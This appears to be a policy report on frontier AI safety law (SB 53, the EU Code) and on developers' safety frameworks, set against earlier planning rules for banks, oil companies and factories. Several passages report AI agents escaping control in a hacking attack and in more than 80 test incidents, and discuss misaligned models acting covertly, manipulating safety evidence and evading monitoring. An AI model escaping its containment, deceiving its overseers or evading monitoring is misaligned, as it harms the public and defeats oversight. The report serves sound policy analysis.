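The investigators worked on OpenAI's terms, because SB 53 gives nobody the right to investigate such an event independently. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, and they examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

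The casualty requirement is a serious weakness in a law meant to give early warning. When a model escapes and harms nobody, its developer still learns that its safeguards are falling behind its models' abilities, and regulators would learn the same if they heard about it. OpenAI has admitted to California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless someone was injured or the deception clause applied.

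The Code sets a lower threshold for reporting. A signatory must report any serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement. There is no minimum number of victims. Later reports must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns the company found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, though it is unclear whether the Code covers in-house tests of unreleased models.

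### Enforcement so far

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office's requests of 24 August 2026 were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties under the AI Act. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

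The AI Office's August requests for information covered the whole industry and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing. But they let the office ask how a company's safeguards work and threaten a fine if the answers are misleading. No California agency has a comparable routine. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

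California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored them. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

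The suit does not appear to be an SB 53 case. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisances as its legal bases. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the nuisance claim. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

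Some of the accusations closely resemble SB 53 violations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and failed to comply with its own internal policies. But an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework, and SB 53 bans misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. General assurances about secure testing may fall outside both categories.

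The remedies are another likely reason for Bonta's choice. SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let a court order a company to change what it does. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI to test its most capable models until specified containment and monitoring were in place. Such an order would specify which safeguards must be working and what happens if they are not, two questions in the planning test that SB 53 leaves open. But it would apply to only one company, and would come only after an attack had shown that the safeguards were missing.

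In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm their technology causes. They cite the companies' own warnings that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and ask for a court order instead of damages. They cannot seek SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can pursue. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to show that it has lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is hard to do when the main harm is a disaster that has not happened yet.

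## What developers have published under these laws

If a company has a plan for superintelligence, some of it should appear in its published safety documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the most detailed example because it wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps its more ambitious plans in others that it calls voluntary. In the voluntary documents, it names automated AI research as a capability to prepare for, says when it may arrive and sets target dates for safeguards. The law requires none of this, and Anthropic may change these plans at any time. Outside reviewers have found that the company's published evidence does not fully support its conclusions about risk.

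### A framework for the law and a policy by choice

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that SB 53 lists, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It also describes the company's capability tiers and safeguards, and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

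Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, which includes existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that it addresses statutory definitions such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents. The plain meaning covers the slow loss of control that the state definitions miss, because it does not require a single incident or a set number of deaths.

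Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covers more of the danger from superintelligence than California's SB 53 requires, but the law's penalties may not apply to it. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, and if the policy is not legally Anthropic's framework, breaking a promise in it does not violate that rule. California's attorney general could argue that the policy does count, since the act defines a framework by its contents and the policy contains many protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could answer that it told the public which document was its legal framework.

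The ban on misleading statements might be easier to apply, because it also covers statements outside the framework. But if a company describes a target as a goal, missing it does not make the original statement false.

### How Anthropic defines automated research

The policy sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. The last, "Automated R&D", covers AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for it only in AI research. The company will consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

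- its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times the present cost;
- AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because AI is automating the research.

Progress has doubled in pace when a company achieves in one year what would otherwise have taken two. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so a company that achieved an 81-fold gain in one year would have doubled its pace. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

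The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision covers the case where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, so the overall pace stays constant. The company decided that this would not meet the threshold, since a steady pace gives some reason to expect that pace to continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It is less helpful for detecting a gradual loss of control, because staff could stop understanding their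 own company's research even if its overall pace stayed the same.

Anthropic's last threshold is automated research, the point at which AI systems begin to drive their own improvement. Its policy sets no further levels, each with its own safeguards, between that point and superintelligence. The company says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on future tests or safeguards, and that it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. This is the same argument against detailed planning that Amodei used about 2023, applied to the models of the next few years.

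### Target dates for safeguards

Anthropic sets dates in another voluntary document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In goals published on 5 May 2026, it wrote that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027". It expected to have met most of its goals by then. One goal was to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, in which Anthropic would keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by the models themselves.

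This is close to the planning sentence in the first section's example. Anthropic names a capability its models lack, estimates when it may arrive and lists safeguards that should be working by then. The dates also let outsiders notice problems. For example, Anthropic's target date for a broad programme to strengthen its security was 1 July 2027, several months after automated research might arrive, and it left the programme off the list of goals it expected to have met by the earlier date.

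The company had also postponed the first phase of its most experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026. It said it wanted to use the resources for the broader security programme. It had also come to doubt that isolated computer networks, one of the options, would be feasible in the next year or two, "when powerful AI may be developed". Without a date, nobody outside the company would have known about the delay or been able to disagree with it.

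Anthropic met another goal, a promise to find "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. It built an automated system and compared it with the reward programmes it had run to test its biological weapons filters between April and September. The goal was specific enough for the company to measure the result.

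But voluntary goals can also be removed. In May 2026 the company removed a goal on data retention and decided not to set another dated one, because it thought its other internal processes would complete the work. That may be true, but it left outsiders with no deadline to check. A later edition added a new kind of goal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic committed to publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

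The table applies the planning test to the two current documents and to the policy as it stood in May 2025, before SB 53. The future capability used in the test is automated AI research.

| Question | Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Roadmap (May 2026 goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names a future capability?** | Yes, with two levels of automated AI research | Yes, with one level | Yes |
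| **Gives a date or trigger?** | Trigger only | Trigger only, but an expected doubling is enough | Yes, "as soon as early 2027" |
| **States the safeguards needed by then?** | Yes, as required standards | Partly, as company projects | Yes, with target dates |
| **Assigns people and resources?** | Partly, with one responsible officer | Partly, with one responsible officer | No staffing or budget in the public version |
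| **Accepts a consequence if not ready?** | Yes, no training or deployment | Only in certain competitive situations | No, but Anthropic will report missed goals |

The responsible officer must oversee the "allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, but Anthropic does not publish how many people work on each safeguard. The unredacted roadmap, which all full-time employees can read, may contain more detail.

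### What Anthropic promises if the safeguards are late

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had already promised in the first version, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

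Anthropic dropped the general promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated research threshold) only in particular competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
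| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

In a close race, the third situation seems the most likely of the three. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause. The clarification adds no duty, because a company always has that freedom.

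Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors did. The argument has some force, but the new policy sets no fixed point at which a missing safeguard would require the company to stop.

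If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to a danger other companies already create, the policy requires the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the decision. The trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. After the decision is approved, the company must publish an analysis of how its competitors' capabilities affected it.

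Anthropic similarly plans to do less at the automated research threshold than it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers be able to argue that even well-resourced states could not steal or misuse their models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends checking whether the AI systems themselves have manipulated the evidence for their own safety. These recommendations are better suited to superintelligence than most of the company's own projects are, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

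### What changed after the laws, and why

Anthropic began to loosen its policy before the governor signed SB 53, and it dropped its general promise to pause eight weeks after the law took effect. The timing of that later change fits the worry that companies promise less when their promises are binding. The earlier changes began in October 2024, when Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one, because it thought that dangerous capabilities did not fall neatly into levels. Two months later it stopped requiring its current security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders.

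Anthropic's separate compliance framework is another reason to doubt that SB 53 caused the change. Because its voluntary policy was already outside that framework, the company had less need to weaken the policy to avoid a fine. Competition, the reason the company gives, explains the rewrite at least as well. Outsiders cannot rule out that the company's lawyers also preferred weaker wording.

The same caution applies to improvements. The rewrite introduced the roadmap and a series of risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only in-house. These came after SB 53, but the act requires neither a roadmap nor a public report on in-house models. The risk reports also had a voluntary predecessor. According to its policy page, Anthropic promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to report on the sabotage risk from future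 models that were clearly more capable. Its stated reason was that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the company's threshold for automated research.

Legislators based the laws on companies' voluntary frameworks, so a company's document may match the law only because legislators copied it. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar companies inside and outside its scope, or find a change that a company attributes to the law. Anthropic cites the law as the reason for its compliance framework.

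Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", when models become more capable or competition grows. This is true of the promises in its compliance framework, because the company must publish and justify any material change. Its promise to pause was in a separate document, and Anthropic voluntarily published its reasons for dropping that promise.

Other developers also addressed automated AI research voluntarily, in frameworks they published in 2025 before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels for AI self-improvement. If a model reached the higher level, meaning it could fully automate AI research, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 included a threshold for models that could fully automate the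 work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 included AI research in a broader category of advanced autonomy.

Other companies wrote less about the subject. Meta's framework of February 2025 focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. In August 2025 xAI measured the risk of losing control of a model partly by how often the model lied in a standard test, and set the limit at just under half the time. None of the five companies gave a date by which it expected research to be automated.

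SB 53 probably makes the most difference at companies that had written the least before it. A framework that covered only weapons and cyberattacks would leave out models evading control, which the act lists as a cause of catastrophic risk. But the act would not require the company to adopt OpenAI's rule about halting development. Such rules are voluntary, and four developers, including OpenAI, have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

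The EU Code's effects are harder to see from outside because signatories may keep their frameworks private. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers find no public framework at a European company, the company may still have written one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text drawn mainly from the Code, shows roughly what such a document might look like. It mixes sample wording with blank sections, and each company would have to supply its own commitments.

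### Whether the published reasoning holds up

Anthropic's D+ for existential safety in the institute's index reflects a broad judgement of the company's strategy. METR has applied a narrower and more demanding test, checking whether the evidence in Anthropic's risk reports supports their conclusions.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, although METR had also seen unpublished material.

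The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It runs to 186 pages, according to a blogger's close reading, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier view of the risk from chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for 11 months. It became less confident about automated research because its best tests of research ability had become too easy for its newest models.

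On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the flaws it knows about would cause little expected harm, and that a severe, hidden flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If such a flaw existed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore depends heavily on the models either being too weak to do serious damage in secret or having no such flaw.

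METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

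METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions, but such a right can still influence a reviewer who hopes to be invited back.

The most important finding for planning is that METR thought the risk was low because of limited model abilities. A safety argument of this kind becomes weaker with every more capable model and fails completely for superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a simple argument of this kind may work only at first, and that developers will later need evidence from monitoring, restrictions on the models and tests of their behaviour. The state laws do not require a company to say when it expects its present argument to fail, and the failure conditions that the Code requires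 need not give advance warning.

### A threshold crossed in a stock market filing

METR examined automated research again in November 2026, this time with much greater access to unpublished data. In the August report, Anthropic had written that early indicators showed progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of that report that the factor was 1.97 (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). At that rate, the company would make almost two years' worth of its former progress in one year. The published statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its threshold.

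In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Experts with access to the data could therefore disagree about whether the models had already reached the trigger for the company's most important safeguards.

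The public cannot settle the question, because it has not seen most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the missing material includes forecasts of how future models will perform, which readers would need to judge whether the safeguards will be ready in time.

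Anthropic has responded to this problem by letting outsiders see more than it can publish. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. These arrangements also go further than SB 53 requires.

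Anthropic first told investors that it had met the threshold in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner traces the change through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

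Anthropic based that determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had reached the threshold, although it called that assessment uncertain. The policy's use of the word "expect" is a strength, because progress can be measured only after the research is done. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much it expected them to speed up its research, or when.

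The determination also showed that the wording of a trigger can affect which rules apply. Anthropic's commitments to delay and its strictest requirement for outside review apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the threshold. It is unclear how many of those rules apply yet if the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in the same filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

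Under the targets published in May, Anthropic's "eyes on everything" monitoring was due on 1 January 2027, more than seven weeks after the determination. If Anthropic kept that target, the safeguard could be late by the company's own standard, or on time if the models it expects do not arrive until the new year. Outsiders can raise this question because Anthropic published both a threshold and a date, but they cannot answer it without the forecasts that the company withheld.

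At the end of November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). SB 53 did not require it to stop, and the decision is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise. But the pause does not by itself prevent Anthropic from using unreleased models in its own research, where it expects the acceleration to happen.

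## Evidence from earlier laws that made companies plan

Anthropic chose to publish dates for its safeguards, so its roadmap isn't evidence of what companies would write if a law required dates, but laws in other industries offer some. Since 1990, US law has required oil companies to plan for their worst possible spill, and since 2010 it has required large banks to plan for their own collapse. Fourteen states have made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. The bank regulators rejected weak plans, and several banks reorganised themselves as a result. The oil regulator approved a plan from BP that proved almost useless when a well blew out.

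### Living wills for banks

The investment bank Lehman Brothers had made no specific preparations for bankruptcy when it failed in 2008. This contributed to the disruption that followed, according to *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations* (2016), by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks. In 2008 the government could either let an unprepared company collapse or rescue it with public money.

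Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by requiring large banking groups, at first those with at least $50 billion in assets, to file resolution plans, usually called living wills. A plan must explain how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly, without a government rescue and without serious damage to the economy. The process has five steps:

1. The company files its plan by a set date, with a public section and a confidential one.
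2. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC each review it.
3. If both find that the plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they send the company a list of deficiencies and a deadline.
4. If the company misses the deadline or its corrections are inadequate, the two agencies may together demand more capital or cash reserves, or restrict the company's growth and activities.
5. If the deficiencies remain two years after that, the agencies may order the company to sell parts of its business.

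The Federal Reserve and the FDIC must both agree before a company faces any sanction. In 2014 the FDIC's board found that the plans of all eleven companies in the first group were not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so the companies only had to improve their next plans. This rule protects companies from one regulator's mistake, but it also lets them avoid sanctions for a plan that one regulator finds not credible.

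A bank must have triggers that detect financial trouble "in sufficient time" to prepare, and the reviewers check whether it has based the decision to file for bankruptcy on an estimate of the money it would then need. For example, a bank that needs $30 billion to keep its subsidiaries running through bankruptcy must file while it still has $30 billion. SB 53 has no similar rule connecting a capability threshold to the time a safeguard takes to build.

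### The plans that regulators rejected in 2016

The banks filed their first plans in July 2012, and the regulators found significant gaps in them. Their second plans, filed in 2013, relied on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. Some banks had not identified the structural changes that an orderly bankruptcy would require.

On 13 April 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) named five banks whose third-round plans had failed: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The banks had until 1 October to fix the deficiencies. The agencies found that Bank of America had an inadequate model for estimating how much cash its subsidiaries would need. Bank of New York Mellon had made too little progress in identifying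 the services that its subsidiaries shared. JPMorgan had too few realistic options for selling businesses, and no contingency plan if its strategy for shrinking its trading operations failed.

JPMorgan Chase's *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016) describes what the bank did in the next five and a half months. It created a holding company with no outside debt and began moving assets into it, so that money for the subsidiaries would be ready before a crisis. It signed a binding agreement to get that money to the right subsidiaries, increased its cash reserves and decided to merge two of its American brokerage companies. It also identified 16 businesses it could sell, analysed the likely buyers for each, and filled electronic data rooms with the documents a buyer would want to inspect.

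The filing is JPMorgan's own account, and the bank had good reason to make itself look good after failing a review, but the regulators had the confidential version. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) reported that the regulators had accepted the corrections from JPMorgan and three of the other banks. Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three deficiencies, so the regulators barred it from setting up international banking entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They also threatened to cap the size of its non-bank and brokerage business if its next attempt, due in March 2017, failed too. A year later, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017) reported no deficiencies at any of the eight largest banks, including Wells Fargo.

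Gould (2026), in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, objects to how the regulators obtained this result. Gould is the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, and he used to draft living wills himself. He argues that the regulators failed the 2015 plans for not meeting expectations they had never made public, and then introduced costly capital and cash requirements through guidance that was supposed to be optional. The regulators had sent the banks detailed guidance in August 2014 and February 2015, so the banks knew which subjects to cover, though perhaps not how good an answer had to be. Gould also says that the guidance led banks to reshape their organisations, which confirms that the process had real effects.

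### Would the bank plans work?

Investors who expect the government to rescue a failing bank accept a lower return because they expect smaller losses. A believable living will should make a rescue less likely and so raise the return the bank has to offer. *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) tested this with data from 2009 to 2016. It compared banks that had to file living wills with a weighted mix of other banks that had closely matched them before the requirement. The requirement raised the banks' annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about 10% of their total funding costs. The effect was stronger at banks that had already looked most dangerous to the financial system. The cost of deposits barely changed, which fits the explanation, since depositors already had insurance.

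Large banks also faced other new rules in those years. Different groups of banks had to file their first plans at different times, which helps separate the effects of the plans from those of the other rules, but it is still difficult to separate them completely. The study also measures what investors believed, and investors could be wrong. None of the eight largest American banks has failed since the first filings, so nobody has had to carry out one of their plans.

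Other banks' plans did not help much when the banks failed. Gould points out that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse followed its plan in 2023. The Swiss finance minister said that winding up Credit Suisse according to its plan would have been legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. For Silicon Valley Bank, American regulators tried one approach on a Friday and used an emergency exception on the Sunday, and Gould doubts that anyone had planned for that combination. He thinks the plans were written to satisfy compliance requirements and are too long for managers to use in an emergency. In a May 2026 statement, Gould (2026) wrote that the failure of one of the largest banks would "almost certainly not" go according to its plan.

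*Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025) reaches a less sweeping conclusion about a separate set of plans, which banks file with the FDIC. Those plans favoured a "bridge bank", a temporary bank that keeps a failed one open, but the bridge banks set up in 2023 quickly lost deposits and value. Hill, who leads the FDIC, wants to spend less effort on hypothetical scenarios and more on testing what banks can do. For example, a list of key employees in a filed plan soon goes out of date, so he thinks the regulator should check that the bank can produce an accurate list on the day it fails. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting the information in these plans by more than half, S&P Global reported.

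Credit Suisse's plan also had a flaw that nobody noticed. It depended on making bondholders absorb losses, but American investors held some of the bonds. Hill says US officials saw possible legal challenges under American securities law. A full rehearsal might have exposed the problem years earlier.

Regulators have been less critical in recent reviews. The Federal Reserve and FDIC found no deficiencies or lesser shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that in September the regulators doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but issued no formal deficiency. Banks may have become much better at planning since 2016, but the American Express decision suggests that regulators may also have become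 more reluctant to reject a plan.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act requires operators of tankers, oil terminals and offshore wells to plan for a worst-case spill. They must arrange in advance for the people and equipment they would need, and hold drills. They generally may not operate without an approved plan. As written, the act does well on the planning test because it specifies an event the company has not experienced, requires resources to be ready, and sets a serious consequence for failing to comply.

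In 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

BP's plan assumed a worst-case spill of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the peak flow that government scientists later estimated. But BP overestimated how much oil it could recover. The plan listed equipment that could supposedly recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. By the government's estimate, skimming vessels collected only about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels that left the well, an average of about 1,700 barrels a day.

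Smaller mistakes suggest that nobody at BP or the agency had read the plan carefully. The plan listed walruses and sea otters, which do not live in the Gulf, among the wildlife a spill might harm. It also gave contact details for a scientist who had died in 2005. Members of Congress found that four other large oil companies had filed nearly identical plans, some of which also mentioned walruses.

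The most serious omission concerned how to stop the flow from a blown-out well. The national commission that investigated the disaster found in *Deep Water* (2011) that neither the industry nor the government had been ready to contain a blowout at such a depth. Engineers had to design and test equipment while the oil was flowing. A steel dome failed when icy crystals clogged it, and pumping heavy mud into the well also failed. A tightly fitting cap stopped the flow on 15 July 2010. Since engineers produced a working cap within three months, the industry could probably have built one in advance. Later that year, regulators began requiring companies to show that they had access to such equipment before they drilled in deep water.

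### Pollution plans without required results

Bank collapses and huge oil spills are too rare to test statistically whether planning prevents harm. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, studied a more routine kind of planning in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen states had passed laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals, look for ways to reduce them and write a plan. The laws did not specify the size of the reduction, and Massachusetts did not even require factories to carry out their plans.

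Bennear used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare the change in toxic releases at plants under a planning law with the change at plants elsewhere. The plants that had to plan cut their releases by roughly 30% more and were more likely to change their production methods to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

The plants reported their own releases, and only when they used more than a certain amount of a chemical. In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear found that some of the apparent improvement came from plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold. The true effect of planning could therefore be smaller than 30%. Even a smaller effect would be striking, because the laws did not require plants to pollute less.

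One likely explanation is that the laws made managers look for savings they had overlooked. A factory that loses solvent through a leaking valve pays for solvent it never uses, so fixing the valve reduces both pollution and costs. After a few years, managers would have found most of the cheap improvements, which would also explain why the effect faded.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer explain when it makes sense to regulate a company's planning. A regulator can usually require a particular technology if companies are similar, or limit harm directly if it can measure the harm. Planning requirements make sense when companies differ and the regulator cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI largely fits this description, since nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has not happened.

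But Coglianese and Lazer also warn that when a company's interests conflict with the public's, it may plan to serve its own, so the regulator has to check both the plan and how the company carries it out. The conflict is sharper in AI than in the factories that Bennear studied. Repairing a valve can save money, while holding back a model until its monitoring system works may give a competitor several months' lead. Her results are encouraging for cheap safeguards, but they are little evidence of whether companies would adopt expensive ones.

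### Clarke's "fantasy documents"

The sociologist Lee Clarke was more pessimistic about planning in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that when organisations have to plan for a disaster they have almost no experience of, they tend to produce "fantasy documents". Nobody knows what would work, so the plan cannot guide action. Instead, it serves as a symbol that reassures the public and regulators that experts have the danger under control.

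Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protecting Americans during a nuclear war. Planners made these tasks look manageable by comparing them with familiar ones. Civil defence officials, for instance, drew on experience with hurricanes and other peacetime disasters. Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying, and many may have believed what they wrote.

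BP's plan, written ten years after Clarke's book, closely matches his description. By listing skimming vessels, it made a blowout a mile under the sea look like a larger version of an ordinary spill. The early bank plans also fit his description, because they worked only if customers, investors and regulators all behaved as the plans needed them to. If Gould is right that a large bank's failure will not follow its plan, even the improved versions are partly fantasies.

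However, Clarke's argument does not account for what JPMorgan did in 2016. The assets in its new holding company and its agreement to support its subsidiaries would be useful in many kinds of failure, including ones that its plan does not describe. A company can therefore make useful preparations even while writing an unrealistic account of a disaster. Regulators also had more experience to draw on than Clarke's planners did, because banks have failed for centuries and bankruptcy courts have long divided up insolvent companies. Given the bank case, Clarke's argument applies only to events much less familiar than a bankruptcy, such as superintelligence.

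### What made some plans useful

| | Bank plans | Offshore oil plans before 2010 | State pollution plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event or goal** | The bank's own failure | The worst possible spill | Fewer toxic chemicals |
| **Review** | Two regulators, with detailed criticism over several rounds | One regulator, which approved BP's plan despite obvious errors | Varied between states |
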